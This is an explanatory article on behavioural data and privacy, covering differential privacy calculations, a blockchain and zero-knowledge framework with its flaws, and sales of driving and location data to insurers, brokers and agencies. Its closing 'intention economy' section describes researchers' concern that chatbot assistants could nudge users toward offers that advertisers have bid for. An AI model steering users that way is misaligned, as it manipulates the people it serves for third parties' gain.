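The number ε is the privacy loss. At zero, the results don't depend on anyone's data and are useless. At 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. At 10, it can make a result up to about 22,000 times more likely, so the guarantee is very weak. Many systems use a slightly weaker version that adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side, to allow for rare failures.

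Randomised response is the simplest method, and it is older than the definition. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Suppose that an energy company wants to know how many of 10,000 homes are occupied at 14:00, and that the true figure is 30%. Each home's gateway reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. The expected share of "yes" answers is

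0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40.

So the company receives about 4,000 "yes" answers, of which 2,250 are true and 1,750 false. It knows the probabilities, so it can work backwards:

(0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30.

A single answer does not prove whether a home is occupied, but a "yes" raises the probability that it is from 30% to 56%. An occupied home is three times as likely to send a "yes" as an empty one, so e^ε is 3 and the privacy loss, ε, is ln 3, or about 1.1.

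The randomness makes the estimate less accurate, giving it a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The company will usually get a result between 28% and 32%, which is good enough for planning a power grid. For a street of 100 homes, the standard error is nearly 9 points, and the estimate could easily come out at 15% or 45%.

A company could get a far more accurate total by collecting the true answers and adding noise only to their sum. With the same ε, the total for 3,000 homes would typically be off by about one home, compared with about 87 under randomised response. But everyone would have to trust the company with their true answers. Secure aggregation or a sealed cloud can get closer to this accuracy with less trust, because either can keep individual answers hidden while noise is added to the total.

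### Why a whole day is hard to hide

Privacy losses add up across reports. If the gateway reports every hour with fresh randomness, the loss over a day can reach 24 ln 3, or about 26.4. The limit on the ratio of probabilities then rises from 3 to 3^24, or about 282 billion.

That is the worst case, in which someone compares two days that differ in every hour. It is plausible, because a burglar would like to know whether a family is at home or away on holiday. A guess between the two based on one report would be right 75% of the time, while going with the majority of 24 reports would be right about 99.5% of the time.

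The gateway could instead divide the original ln 3 equally among the day's 24 hourly reports. Each report would then be true only 51.1% of the time, and the hourly estimate for 10,000 homes would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The company would need about 6.4 million homes to restore the original accuracy.

A device can avoid some of this by choosing its random answer once and repeating it. Google's RAPPOR system, which collected settings from the Chrome browser from 2014, did this for facts that rarely change, such as a person's home page. But occupancy changes several times a day. If the gateway kept one fixed answer for "occupied" and another for "empty", a switch between them would show when someone left the house.

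Added noise protects people less when their behaviour is habitual. If someone goes out every Tuesday morning, each week's data gives a new noisy answer to the same question, and over a year the noise largely averages out. Differential privacy therefore works much better for a one-off question about many people than for a continuous record of each person.

### Settings in real systems

The size of ε means little without knowing what it covers, which may be a person's whole history, one day of it or a single message:

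| System | Privacy loss | What the limit covers | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's macOS, 2016 (emoji, new words and two other uses) | Up to 16 | One person's data for one day | Only common items stand out from the noise |
| Google's COVID-19 mobility reports, 2020 | 2.64 | One person's data for one day | Gaps where there was too little data |
| Gboard word prediction, 2023 | About 4.5 to 15.6 | One device's part in training a model | Low enough for Google to require it in future models |
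| VaultGemma, Google's 2025 language model | At most 2 | One passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) | About 11% on a trivia test, against 40% for a similar model without noise |

Apple didn't publish the first figure at the time. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out in 2017 by reverse-engineering the software. Each item had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but a Mac could send several a day, and the allowance reset daily. The total could reach 480 in a month, a level at which the formula guarantees practically nothing. Apple's noise still made any one message harder to read, and the company also removed identifiers, but neither measure mathematically limited what Apple could learn over time.

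The Gboard figures come from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who state the privacy loss in a different unit. The table shows the range after a standard conversion, with δ set at one in ten billion. The models did well partly because Google first trained them on public text, which needs no protection. Only two of the more than twenty models also used secure aggregation, so for the others Google's servers could in principle access individual updates before adding the noise.

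VaultGemma has the lowest figure but covers the least, because its limit applies to each passage separately, including when a hundred passages describe the same person's habits. Even this narrow protection greatly reduces performance, to roughly the level of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

### An assistant can't lose its user in a crowd

Differential privacy makes the result nearly the same whether or not any one person's data are included. But a personal assistant is useful only if its answers depend strongly on its user's own data, such as their calendar.

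The formula shows how bad it would be. Suppose that an assistant has to say which of k equally likely people its user is meeting today. If its answer is ε-differentially private with respect to the calendar, it can be right with a probability of at most

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1).

With ε at ln 3 and 20 possible people, that is 3 ÷ 22, or about 14%. A keyboard can work from what millions of people tend to type, but other people's data does not contain the user's own appointment. LongNAP's best predictions also depended on each person's own history.

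The sealed clouds also hide the user's name and internet address. This does not reduce the quality of the answer, but it conceals only who sent the request. An email that needs a reply usually contains both people's names, and as Dittmar and colleagues note, the server that answers has to read them.

For an assistant, then, protection depends on who can read the data and for how long. A sealed server that deletes each request after answering it limits both, but an assistant also needs notes about the user's habits. If the server keeps nothing, the phone or laptop has to store those notes and send the relevant ones with every request. That local store needs at least as much protection as Recall's, and malware that waits for the owner to sign in could read it in the same way.

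## Separating behaviour from identity with cryptography

Keeping everything on one device may suit a personal assistant, but the driver's trip home involves servers at the office, along the road and in the house. Zhang and colleagues want these servers to pool their records without learning whose behaviour they describe. Theirs is probably the fullest design for behavioural data from several places, and each of its three layers addresses a different threat:

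- The sensing layer checks that a user is registered without asking for a name, so that servers can't link each record to a person.
- The processing layer makes the servers, or nodes, agree on every new record and store identical copies, so that no single node can quietly change or delete one.
- The management layer checks who may read a record. It also hides from the nodes which kind of record someone wants, because the request can itself be revealing.

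### An identity proof in small numbers

The sensing layer uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it. Here the secret is a private key, a random number that stays with the user. The user's device calculates a public key from the private key and registers the public key with a nearby node. Before uploading anything, the device has to prove that it holds the matching private key.

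The proof works with remainders. Modulo 13, for example, only the remainder after dividing by 13 counts. Suppose that the private key is 5, the device picks a random value of 7 for this one proof, and the challenge is 3. The device answers with

7 − 3 × 5 = −8, which is 5 modulo 13.

This response is correct if adding the challenge times the private key gives the random value again:

5 + 3 × 5 = 20, which is 7 modulo 13.

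The node doesn't know the private key or the random value, so it does the same check on disguised numbers. For instance, the device could disguise a number x as 16^x modulo 53. The public key would then be 24 and the disguised random value 49. Multiplying disguised numbers has the effect of adding the originals, so the node calculates

16^5 × 24^3, which is 49 modulo 53.

That matches, so the node accepts the proof.

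With numbers this small, anyone could find the private key by trying all 13 possibilities. In real systems, the disguised numbers are points on an elliptic curve, and the private key is typically one of about 10^77 possibilities.

The device must commit to its random value before it knows the challenge. Otherwise, a cheat could choose a response of 1 and a challenge of 1, multiply 16 by the public key to get 13, and present 13 as the disguised random value. The cheat would then pass the check without having the private key.

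In the classic version of the proof, the node prevents this by choosing the challenge last. Zhang and colleagues save a round of messages by having the device calculate the challenge as a hash, a short code that changes unpredictably with its input. The input includes the disguised random value, so the cheat can't choose the challenge first. But this works only if the nodes recalculate the hash, and the published description of their check omits that step. The step may be missing only from the write-up, but software that followed the description literally would accept forgeries.

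### Spreading the check over several nodes

The device splits the challenge and the response into shares and sends one of each to every node that manages identities. A response of 5 could become 2, 9 and 7, which add up to 18, or 5 modulo 13. The nodes then exchange their shares, reconstruct the numbers and agree on the result. In tests, Zhang and colleagues used a form of sharing that needs only a quarter of the nodes to recover the numbers, so the check still works if some are offline.

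The splitting is meant to stop one node from deciding alone who gets in. It isn't needed to protect the private key, because even the complete proof doesn't reveal the key.

After a successful check, the nodes give the driver a pass, which is a hash of the public key and a timestamp. At the next place, the driver's device sends the pass with the same public key, and the node compares the pass with a stored copy. This is quick, but the device no longer proves that it holds the private key, so anyone who copies the message could use the pass until it expires, much as Zhou and colleagues reused Apple's tokens on a second Mac. Ordinary encryption would stop an eavesdropper from copying the message, but not a dishonest node that receives it.

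### Requesting a category without naming it

The framework uses function secret sharing for access to stored records. This method splits a function into pieces so that several nodes can compute with it without learning what it is. Here, the function returns 1 for the category the user wants and 0 for every other category. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method from *Private Access Control for Function Secret Sharing*, by Servan-Schreiber, Beyzerov and colleagues.

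Suppose that a user wants driving records. Each category has an access key, which only authorised users hold. The user splits the request into two lists that look random but add up to it modulo 13:

| | Sports | Driving | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Request | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sent to node A | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Sent to node B | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Each node multiplies its numbers by the access keys and adds up the results. Node A gets 153, which is 10 modulo 13, and node B gets 74, which is 9. Adding 10 and 9 gives 19, which is 6 modulo 13, the key for driving.

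To prove knowledge of this key, the user also splits −6 (7 modulo 13) into 4 and 3 and sends one part to each node. Node A now has 10 + 4 = 14, or 1, and node B has 9 + 3 = 12. The two totals add up to 13, which is 0, so the nodes approve the request. This check shows that the user holds the right key for some category but not which one. As in the identity proof, the nodes work with disguised numbers throughout, so the access keys stay hidden from them.

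The nodes can then apply the same lists to the stored records, and the user combines their answers to get the right one. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues report that the permission check makes processing take 1.5 to 3 times as much computation in databases of at least 500,000 items.

If nodes A and B compare their lists, they can see the request. Larger systems can be designed so that more nodes must collude to see it, but the early methods worked best with two. Goel, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Multiparty Distributed Point Functions*, note that in many existing schemes the shares grow exponentially with the number of parties. Damie, Hahn and colleagues (2025) have since reported practical speeds for more parties in *Eliminating Exponential Key Growth in PRG-Based Distributed Point Functions*.

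Dishonest nodes are a bigger difficulty. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues guarantee that unauthorised requests will fail, but only if every node follows the rules. That may be a reasonable assumption for a few carefully chosen organisations, but it is a much harder one to make about roadside units, restaurants and home gateways with different owners.

Ji, Zhang and Ren showed in *Fine-grained Policy Constraints for Distributed Point Function* that a user without a key could forge access in a faster variant of the method. The forger replaces the 1 in the request with a number that cancels out the unknown key. This attack doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' framework because it uses a different variant.

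### How nodes agree on a record

When a new record arrives, the nodes vote on it. Each node sends its vote to all the others, so the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A hundred nodes need about 10,000 messages per round.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this by grouping nearby nodes with similar connections. With ten groups of ten, the group that receives the record needs about 100 messages per round, and its leader then passes the result to the leaders of the other groups. They calculate that cutting the number of voting nodes by 60% leaves 16% of the communication (0.4² = 0.16).

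The saving may make the network less secure. This type of voting tolerates dishonest nodes if they are less than a third of the voters, so 100 nodes can withstand 33 but a group of ten can withstand only three. The other groups appear to pass on the result without voting again. An attacker might therefore need to control only four nodes in one group, instead of 34 in the whole network, to get a false record accepted.

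### What the simulation measured

Zhang and colleagues placed their simulated nodes using check-ins from Gowalla, a former social network on which people shared their locations. They treated 5,349 check-ins around Beijing as the positions of servers, gave each server a value for the quality of its connection and sorted the servers into 23 groups.

On average, grouping reduced the time to reach consensus by 74% and the time to authenticate a user by 56%. The consensus tests used 25 to 125 nodes and the authentication tests used 100 to 2,000, so neither figure comes from the full set. As the network grew to 2,000 nodes, authentication time rose from 0.47 to 9.48 seconds without groups but stayed about the same with them.

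These results are useful, but they only measure speed. The check-ins supplied just coordinates, so the simulation contained no behaviour to protect, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run any attack on privacy.

### Where the separation breaks down

The driver uses the same public key at the office, at the restaurant and at home, so the key is a pseudonym. Each record links it to a place and a time, and a few such records are enough to single out most people. Records from the home gateway make identification easier, since the gateway's location is the driver's address. The proof keeps the driver's name out of the login, but someone with the records can still work it out.

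The nodes also have to read the behaviour, because a server can't infer that the driver wants a quick dinner unless it can compare the new route with earlier ones. Function secret sharing hides what a user asks for, but it doesn't hide the records from the nodes that store them.

Access by category creates another privacy risk, because the framework lets users read their own records and, for sharing, other records in the same category. Taken literally, anyone with the key for "going home" could see when other people go home. The records carry pseudonyms, but a burglar doesn't need a name, only an address and a time.

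Zhang and colleagues rely on a trusted third party to issue the access keys, and that party could keep copies and read every category. A node that records who registered which public key could also link behaviour back to identity directly.

Storing a copy on every node protects records against loss but gives thieves more places to steal them from. If each of 100 nodes independently had a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The framework also doesn't yet cover transmission, and the timing of even well-encrypted messages between the car, the roadside unit and the home would show when the driver passed.

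### Records that nobody can delete

The framework stores records in a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each block contains a hash of the one before. Changing or deleting an old record breaks the links after it. This helps against tampering but conflicts with the right to erasure. Heise online's *Right to erasure* reported that a 2025 draft by the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, advised against storing personal data in a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The board adopted the final *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July.

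A ledger could instead hold only hashes, with the records stored somewhere that allows deletion. But a hash can reveal a simple fact. If it encodes only the minute when someone got home, an attacker can calculate the hashes of all 1,440 minutes in a day and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the final guidelines still don't make clear when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

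### Doubts about elliptic curves

The identity proof and the access check are secure only if nobody can work back from a disguised number to the original. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should also withstand quantum computers.

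The public statements leave room for disagreement about which methods are weak. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, says he was briefed. According to Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, an older method. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the NSA's wording points to the widely used 256-bit curves. Hurst (2026) argues in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the wording is too ambiguous to tell.

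An attacker who could calculate private keys from public ones could pose as any user of the framework and upload false records. Abdolmaleki, Blümel and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Post-Quantum Access Control with Application to Secure Data Retrieval* that quantum computers would threaten the access check in any case, and they designed a replacement. Zero-knowledge proofs that use hashes instead of elliptic curves also exist, so it should be possible to repair the framework, though the proofs would be larger.

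### Other ways to separate people from their records

Several other methods could replace parts of the framework:

| Method | Can servers link a person's visits? | Can servers read the behaviour? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain framework | Yes, by the public key | Yes | A copy on every node |
| New pseudonym at each place | Often, by the pattern of behaviour | Yes | No shared history for predictions |
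| Anonymous credentials | Often, by the pattern of behaviour | Yes | More complex proofs and no shared history |
| Personal data store | Only from what the owner releases | Only what the owner releases | The owner has to protect the store |
| Computing on encrypted data | Yes, if the user has an account | No | Far more computation |

Rotating pseudonyms are the improvement that needs the least computation, because a device can create a new key pair at each place in a fraction of a second. But a person's behaviour patterns can still link the pseudonyms, as they did with the smart meters. If rotation works, the office and the restaurant can't combine their records, so the servers can no longer detect the habit they were supposed to predict.

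Anonymous credentials help when a service needs to know something about a user, such as whether they have a driving licence. An ordinary digital signature on a licence looks the same each time its holder shows it, so it becomes another pseudonym. The international standard for mobile licences recommends single-use signed objects instead. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) points out that the credential then grows with the number of times its holder can show it without being traced. Someone who showed it 20 times a day would need 7,300 of these objects a year.

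The holder of an anonymous credential proves in zero knowledge that they have a valid signature and reveals only the necessary facts. Each proof looks different, so two services can't tell from the credential alone that they have served the same person. *PriSrv* (2026) describes a small, constant-size version for mobile devices. The recent discoveries may also affect two of the best-known methods, BBS and CL, because BBS usually uses elliptic curves and CL usually uses RSA-type mathematics.

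A personal data store keeps the user's history on a phone or server that the user controls. The driver's phone could then itself predict the stop at the restaurant and send only a booking, so the restaurant would learn about one meal instead of a routine. This seems the most natural fit for the driver, since the inference is for the driver's benefit. However, an intruder who opens the store gets the whole history, as with Recall, and a company can still demand access as a condition of service.

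Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, has become much faster. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on encrypted text in 24.6 seconds with one Nvidia A100 chip. An earlier system had needed 602 seconds. With eight of the newer H100 chips, it took 4.94 seconds.

Larger models are still expensive to run on encrypted text. The eight H100 chips took 25.3 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens, or roughly 100 words, with Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024. That doesn't include the time to write an answer. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, this would cost about 17 cents. One chip could probably read the same text unencrypted in about a hundredth of a second, so encryption multiplies the computation by perhaps 20,000. A driver might wait 25 seconds for a restaurant recommendation, but a service that constantly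 updated its predictions for millions of people could hardly afford the computation.

Homomorphic encryption relies on the mathematics of lattices rather than elliptic curves, as do two of the new post-quantum standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic recently weakened the mathematics behind those standards without finding a practical way to break them. The driver's device also has to decrypt the server's prediction before anyone can book a table, and the restaurant then learns when the driver will arrive.

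## Who uses behavioural data, and with what effects

A restaurant that knows when the driver will arrive can have a table ready. The same record also interests insurers, advertisers and the police, and it often reaches them through companies the driver has never heard of:

| Use | Where the data start | Who passes them on | Who acts on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Car or phone app | Reporting agency or data broker | Insurer |
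| Advertising and pricing | App or website | Advertising exchange, broker or pricing consultant | Advertiser or shop |
| Policing | Phone app | Location broker and the seller of a search tool | Police or immigration officers |
| Control at home or work | Lock, camera, car or scanner | Usually nobody | Partner, landlord or employer |

### How driving data reached insurers

General Motors (GM) launched Smart Driver in 2015 as part of OnStar, its connected-car service, and promoted it as a way to drive more safely. According to the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Smart Driver recorded hard braking, acceleration and cornering, high speeds, seat belt use and late-night driving. OnStar also collected the car's position every three seconds while the ignition was on.

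GM began selling these data to Verisk in 2015 and to LexisNexis Risk Solutions in 2019. Both companies compiled reports and ratings on individual drivers and sold them to insurers, some of which used them in part to set premiums. The LexisNexis contract included precise locations, while Verisk's contract forbade GM to supply them. GM also licensed location data to Wejo, a British connected-car data company. Jacobs Engineering bought Wejo's assets in January 2024 and signed its own licence (Constantin, 2026, *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*).

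Most drivers enrolled at the dealership while buying the car. If they tried to decline OnStar's terms, a message warned that they would lose automatic crash response and emergency services. GM's privacy statement suggested that it would ask again before sharing anything with a usage-based insurer. Drivers were also promised that a separate discount programme would share only anonymous data at first. Maryland alleges that GM sold identifiable data on everyone in Smart Driver, whether or not they had joined the discount programme.

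Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that dealers' staff received bonuses for enrolling customers. GM also wrongly told more than 370,000 drivers that they were not enrolled. It later removed them from the programme without telling them, and allegedly left their data with the brokers and insurers.

### Who paid more

Kashmir Hill revealed the sales of driving data in *The New York Times* in March 2024. She interviewed Kenn Dahl, who leased a Chevrolet Bolt and whose insurance premium had risen by 21% in 2022. His LexisNexis file listed 640 trips over six months, with the times, distances and any speeding or hard braking. An insurance agent told him the file had contributed to the increase. But American car insurance prices rose by about 14% that year, so his driving data may explain only a small part of it. Another driver said seven insurers had turned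 him down.

The public evidence doesn't show how many people paid more for insurance or by how much. The Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors* states only that insurers used the data to help set rates "for some consumers". Some drivers may have paid less. California law bars insurers from using such data to set rates, according to Insurance Journal's *GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe* (2026), so the harm there was mainly the exposure of personal data. GM sold names, home addresses and the places where people drove and parked.

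Even an accurate driving record can mislead an insurer. A driver may brake hard because a child has run into the road, and a nurse on night shifts has little choice about driving late.

### What GM has to do now

The Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed settlement with GM in January 2025 and made the order final a year later. The FTC banned GM for five years from disclosing location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, the category of company that supplied the insurers. For 20 years, GM must also:

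- get express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected cars, with exceptions such as helping emergency services;
- let all American consumers request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion;
- let drivers switch off precise location tracking where the car allows it, and opt out of the collection of location and driving data, with limited exceptions.

The ban may not cover a company like Wejo, which handles location data but doesn't necessarily produce reports on consumers. Drivers would have to rely on the consent rule to protect them from such a buyer, and that protection depends largely on whether dealers explain the choice properly. The states' settlement of October 2026 therefore adds training and oversight for dealers, as well as outside assessments of GM's privacy programme.

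GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected, so the settlement works out to about $21 per driver. GM's revenue from selling the data was just over $20 million, far less than the settlement. GM told Smalley that it had ended Smart Driver in 2024 and had since strengthened its privacy practices.

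California had settled separately with GM for $12.75 million in May 2026. That case began when one person requested their own file and found location data in it, according to Times of San Diego (2026). Texas is still suing GM, which its Attorney General accused in 2024 of selling the data of more than 1.5 million Texans. The state seeks a jury trial, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and deletion of the data.

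### Arity and the phone in the passenger seat

An insurer can also get driving data without a connected car. Texas sued Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in January 2025, alleging that they had collected "trillions of miles" of location data from over 45 million people (Claims Journal, *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data*, 2025). Drivers in a separate federal case allege that the companies paid app developers to include Arity's tracking code. The apps allegedly included Life360, a family location app, and Fuel Rewards, which offers petrol discounts (National Law Review, 2026). The code allegedly collected data on location, speed and phone use, which Arity turned into driving scores.

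A phone's speed doesn't show who is driving. The plaintiffs say the code had no reliable way to tell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection* (2026). If so, someone who often takes taxis could get a bad score because of how other people drive.

In March 2026, Judge Jeremy Daniel allowed wiretapping, credit reporting and privacy claims against Allstate to proceed but dismissed others. He agreed with the company that the complaint did not state premiums from before and after the alleged use of the data, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can’t delete class action over alleged secret app tracking*. The surviving claims can carry damages set by statute, so the plaintiffs may win without showing that they paid higher premiums.

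The Texas case has stalled over whether the state can sue Arity in Texas courts. Texas brought the appeal in *State of Texas v. Arity 875, LLC* (Fifteenth Court of Appeals, 2025), so the trial judge presumably sided with Arity. The appeal judges seemed split at a hearing on 21 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

Allstate says that customers choose to share their data after a clear notice, and that in return they can get emergency help, fuel-use tracking and personalised rates. The Star's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers* (2026) also reports insurers' broader argument that monitoring rewards good driving.

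There is good evidence that monitoring makes people drive more safely when they know about it. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a voluntary monitoring programme at a large American insurer. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. Secret monitoring can't have this effect, because drivers who don't know about it have no reason to drive differently.

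### How an advertisement gives away a location

Arity allegedly paid other companies to include its code in their apps, a method common in advertising. A developer adds a software development kit, a ready-made package of code that shows advertisements or measures how people use the app. If the user lets the app read the phone's location, the kit can usually read it too and send it to the kit's maker.

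Advertising auctions spread the data further, even when the app contains no broker's code. When someone opens a free app, it offers its advertising space to an exchange. The exchange sends many potential buyers a bid request, which may contain the phone's advertising ID, its internet address, the name of the app and a location. Each buyer's software decides within about a tenth of a second how much to bid. The highest bidder shows its advertisement, but the losing bidders also receive the data in the request.

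The Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated in *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022) that the online advertising industry broadcasts the average American's online activity or location 747 times a day. Industry rules restrict what losing bidders may keep, but exchanges have little way of checking compliance. In December 2024, the FTC accused the broker Mobilewalla of collecting more than 500 million advertising IDs with precise locations between 2018 and 2020, partly by saving bid requests from auctions it didn't win.

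An advertising ID contains no name, but a phone's location at night usually reveals where its owner lives. In 2021 the Catholic news site The Pillar used commercially available app data to link a phone to Jeffrey Burrill, a senior American priest, and to his use of the gay dating app Grindr. Burrill resigned, and the case is one of the clearest documented examples of harm from the trade in app data. A small publication caused that harm, rather than an advertiser or the state, using data that a broker could have sold to anybody.

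### Surveillance pricing

Surveillance pricing uses data about a person to set the price that person sees. FTC staff published initial findings in January 2025, based on documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets. The suppliers had at least 250 clients. In one example, a new parent sees the more expensive baby thermometers first.

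That example was hypothetical. The findings are strong evidence of what the tools can do, but they don't show how often shops charge individuals different prices or how large the differences are.

Tests of actual prices have found differences, but these seldom depend on a person's behaviour. In 2019 the Minnesota station KARE 11 found that a television in Target's app cost $499.99 far from the shop and $599.99 in its car park. The app had switched to the in-store price because of the customer's location, but presumably it would have shown the same price to anyone else in the car park.

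Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, ran a larger test on the grocery delivery service Instacart in 2025. Their 437 volunteers added the same items from the same shops to their baskets at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said the price tests were random and used no personal data. It ended them that December. The volunteers could not see why their prices differed, so the result is consistent with both random tests and personal pricing.

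California's attorney general opened an investigation into surveillance pricing in January 2026. Because investigators can demand a company's records, they can find out far more easily than shoppers why two prices differ.

Personal prices hurt some customers but not others. Suppose one customer would pay up to $20 for a product and another up to $8. If the shop has to set a single price, it earns more by charging $20 and selling only to the first customer than by charging both $8. With personal prices, the second customer can buy the product too. But if the second customer would pay up to $12, the best single price for the shop is $12, and personal prices would make the first customer pay $20 instead.

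In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) tested personalised pricing on businesses that used the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a group would be worse off. The prices were based on information each business gave about itself when it registered, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra profit behavioural data would bring.

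### Location data that governments buy

The location data from apps and auctions also reach governments. A broker combines them, another company builds a map that officers can search, and an agency pays for access. Agencies have argued that they do not need a warrant for information that anyone can buy.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants, bought access to two such tools, Tangles and Webloc, in 2025. According to a January 2026 report by 404 Media, an officer using Webloc draws a shape on a map and chooses a period, and the software lists the phones that were there. The officer can then follow a phone to other places, including where it is kept overnight. This can reveal the home of someone who attended a demonstration or visited a clinic, even if that person is not a suspect.

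The FBI also buys such information. Its director, Kash Patel, confirmed this to senators in March 2026 and said it had produced valuable intelligence.

It is hard to check how useful the data are, partly because agencies conceal the role the data play in investigations. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that phone locations had helped to find a smuggling tunnel between Mexico and a closed restaurant in Arizona, but the police recorded that a traffic stop had led to the discovery. If agencies leave the purchase of data out of the record, defendants can't dispute it in court.

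In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had broken privacy rules when using purchased location data. One official had used the data to track coworkers.

The evidence on immigration enforcement is more limited. The contracts and manuals show what officers can do, but not how many arrests began with location data. These data identify a phone but not its user's immigration status, which officers would have to find elsewhere or guess.

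### Partners, landlords and employers

Behavioural data can cause harm without leaving the home. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues interviewed 39 survivors of domestic abuse and 50 professionals who work with them. The abusers rarely needed technical skill, because they owned the account, knew the password or had set up the device, and could use its ordinary menus. Encryption and padding don't prevent this kind of abuse, because the abuser can log in.

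A connected car can reveal its driver's location to an estranged partner, and the manufacturer can make this worse by treating only the legal owner as its customer. *The New York Times* reported in December 2023 that a Louisiana woman's estranged husband could locate her Mercedes through its app. She had a restraining order, and a court had given her sole use of the car, but Mercedes refused to end his access because the loan and title were in his name. She eventually found a mechanic who could disable the system.

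Landlords have a similar advantage over tenants. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that the housing authority in New Bedford, Massachusetts, used software to search camera recordings for movement at the doors of tenants it suspected of breaking rules on overnight guests. One woman lost her home after the authority used footage of her former husband's visits. In New York, tenants who objected to app-controlled locks won a settlement in 2019 that entitled them to ordinary keys. These cases show how such harm happens but do not establish how common it is.

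Some employers monitor workers systematically. France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company in December 2023 over data from workers' handheld scanners. The system flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because such speed might mean carelessness, and scanners left idle for ten minutes or more. It also recorded pauses of one to ten minutes, so a worker might have to explain a trip to the toilet. Amazon said it needed the measurements for safety, quality and efficiency.

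Monitoring workers seems to help employers less than they might expect. Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples, covering more than 23,000 workers, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitored workers were slightly more stressed. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

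Monitoring can work well in some cases that an average doesn't show. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Identifiable theft fell by 22% and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because the waiters put more effort into sales. The software looked for particular suspicious transactions, a much narrower task than judging a person's work from every pause.

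### The intention economy

So far, buyers of behavioural data have mostly used records of what people have already done. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), researchers at the University of Cambridge, argue in *Beware the Intention Economy* that companies will increasingly sell predictions of what people are about to do. Advertisers pay to be seen in the attention economy, but in an intention economy they would pay for a signal that someone is planning a trip or wavering between candidates, and for the chance to influence the decision.

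Chaudhary and Penn expect language models to make this possible because people tell chatbots about their plans and worries. An assistant could remember that its user felt overworked and suggest a cinema ticket at the right moment, after cinemas had bid for the suggestion in an auction. It could also adapt its tone to the user's personality. As evidence, Chaudhary and Penn cite statements and research from technology companies, such as OpenAI's request for data that express human intention and an Apple tool that helps apps predict what users will do.

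The writer Doc Searls had earlier used "intention economy" in almost the opposite sense, for a market in which buyers announce what they want and sellers compete for them. The meaning of "Internet of Behaviours" changed in a similar way, from patterns that people declare to patterns that companies collect, although Nyman's later version already went some way in this direction. Salis describes that version as targeting people's "ongoing, intended, imagined or planned behavior", even when nobody knows who they are.

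Someone who types "flights to Lisbon" into a search engine reveals an intention, and advertisers have paid to reach people making such searches for more than 20 years. An American court found that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which gives some idea of how much access to these searches is worth. The Intercept reported in 2018 that Facebook had offered advertisers predictions of which users might soon abandon a brand.

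Companies are also beginning to use chatbot conversations to target advertising. Meta started using people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements in December 2025. A month later, OpenAI announced tests of advertisements in ChatGPT, promising that the advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. Under those terms, an advertiser can still, without seeing the conversation, pay to reach someone who is planning a holiday.

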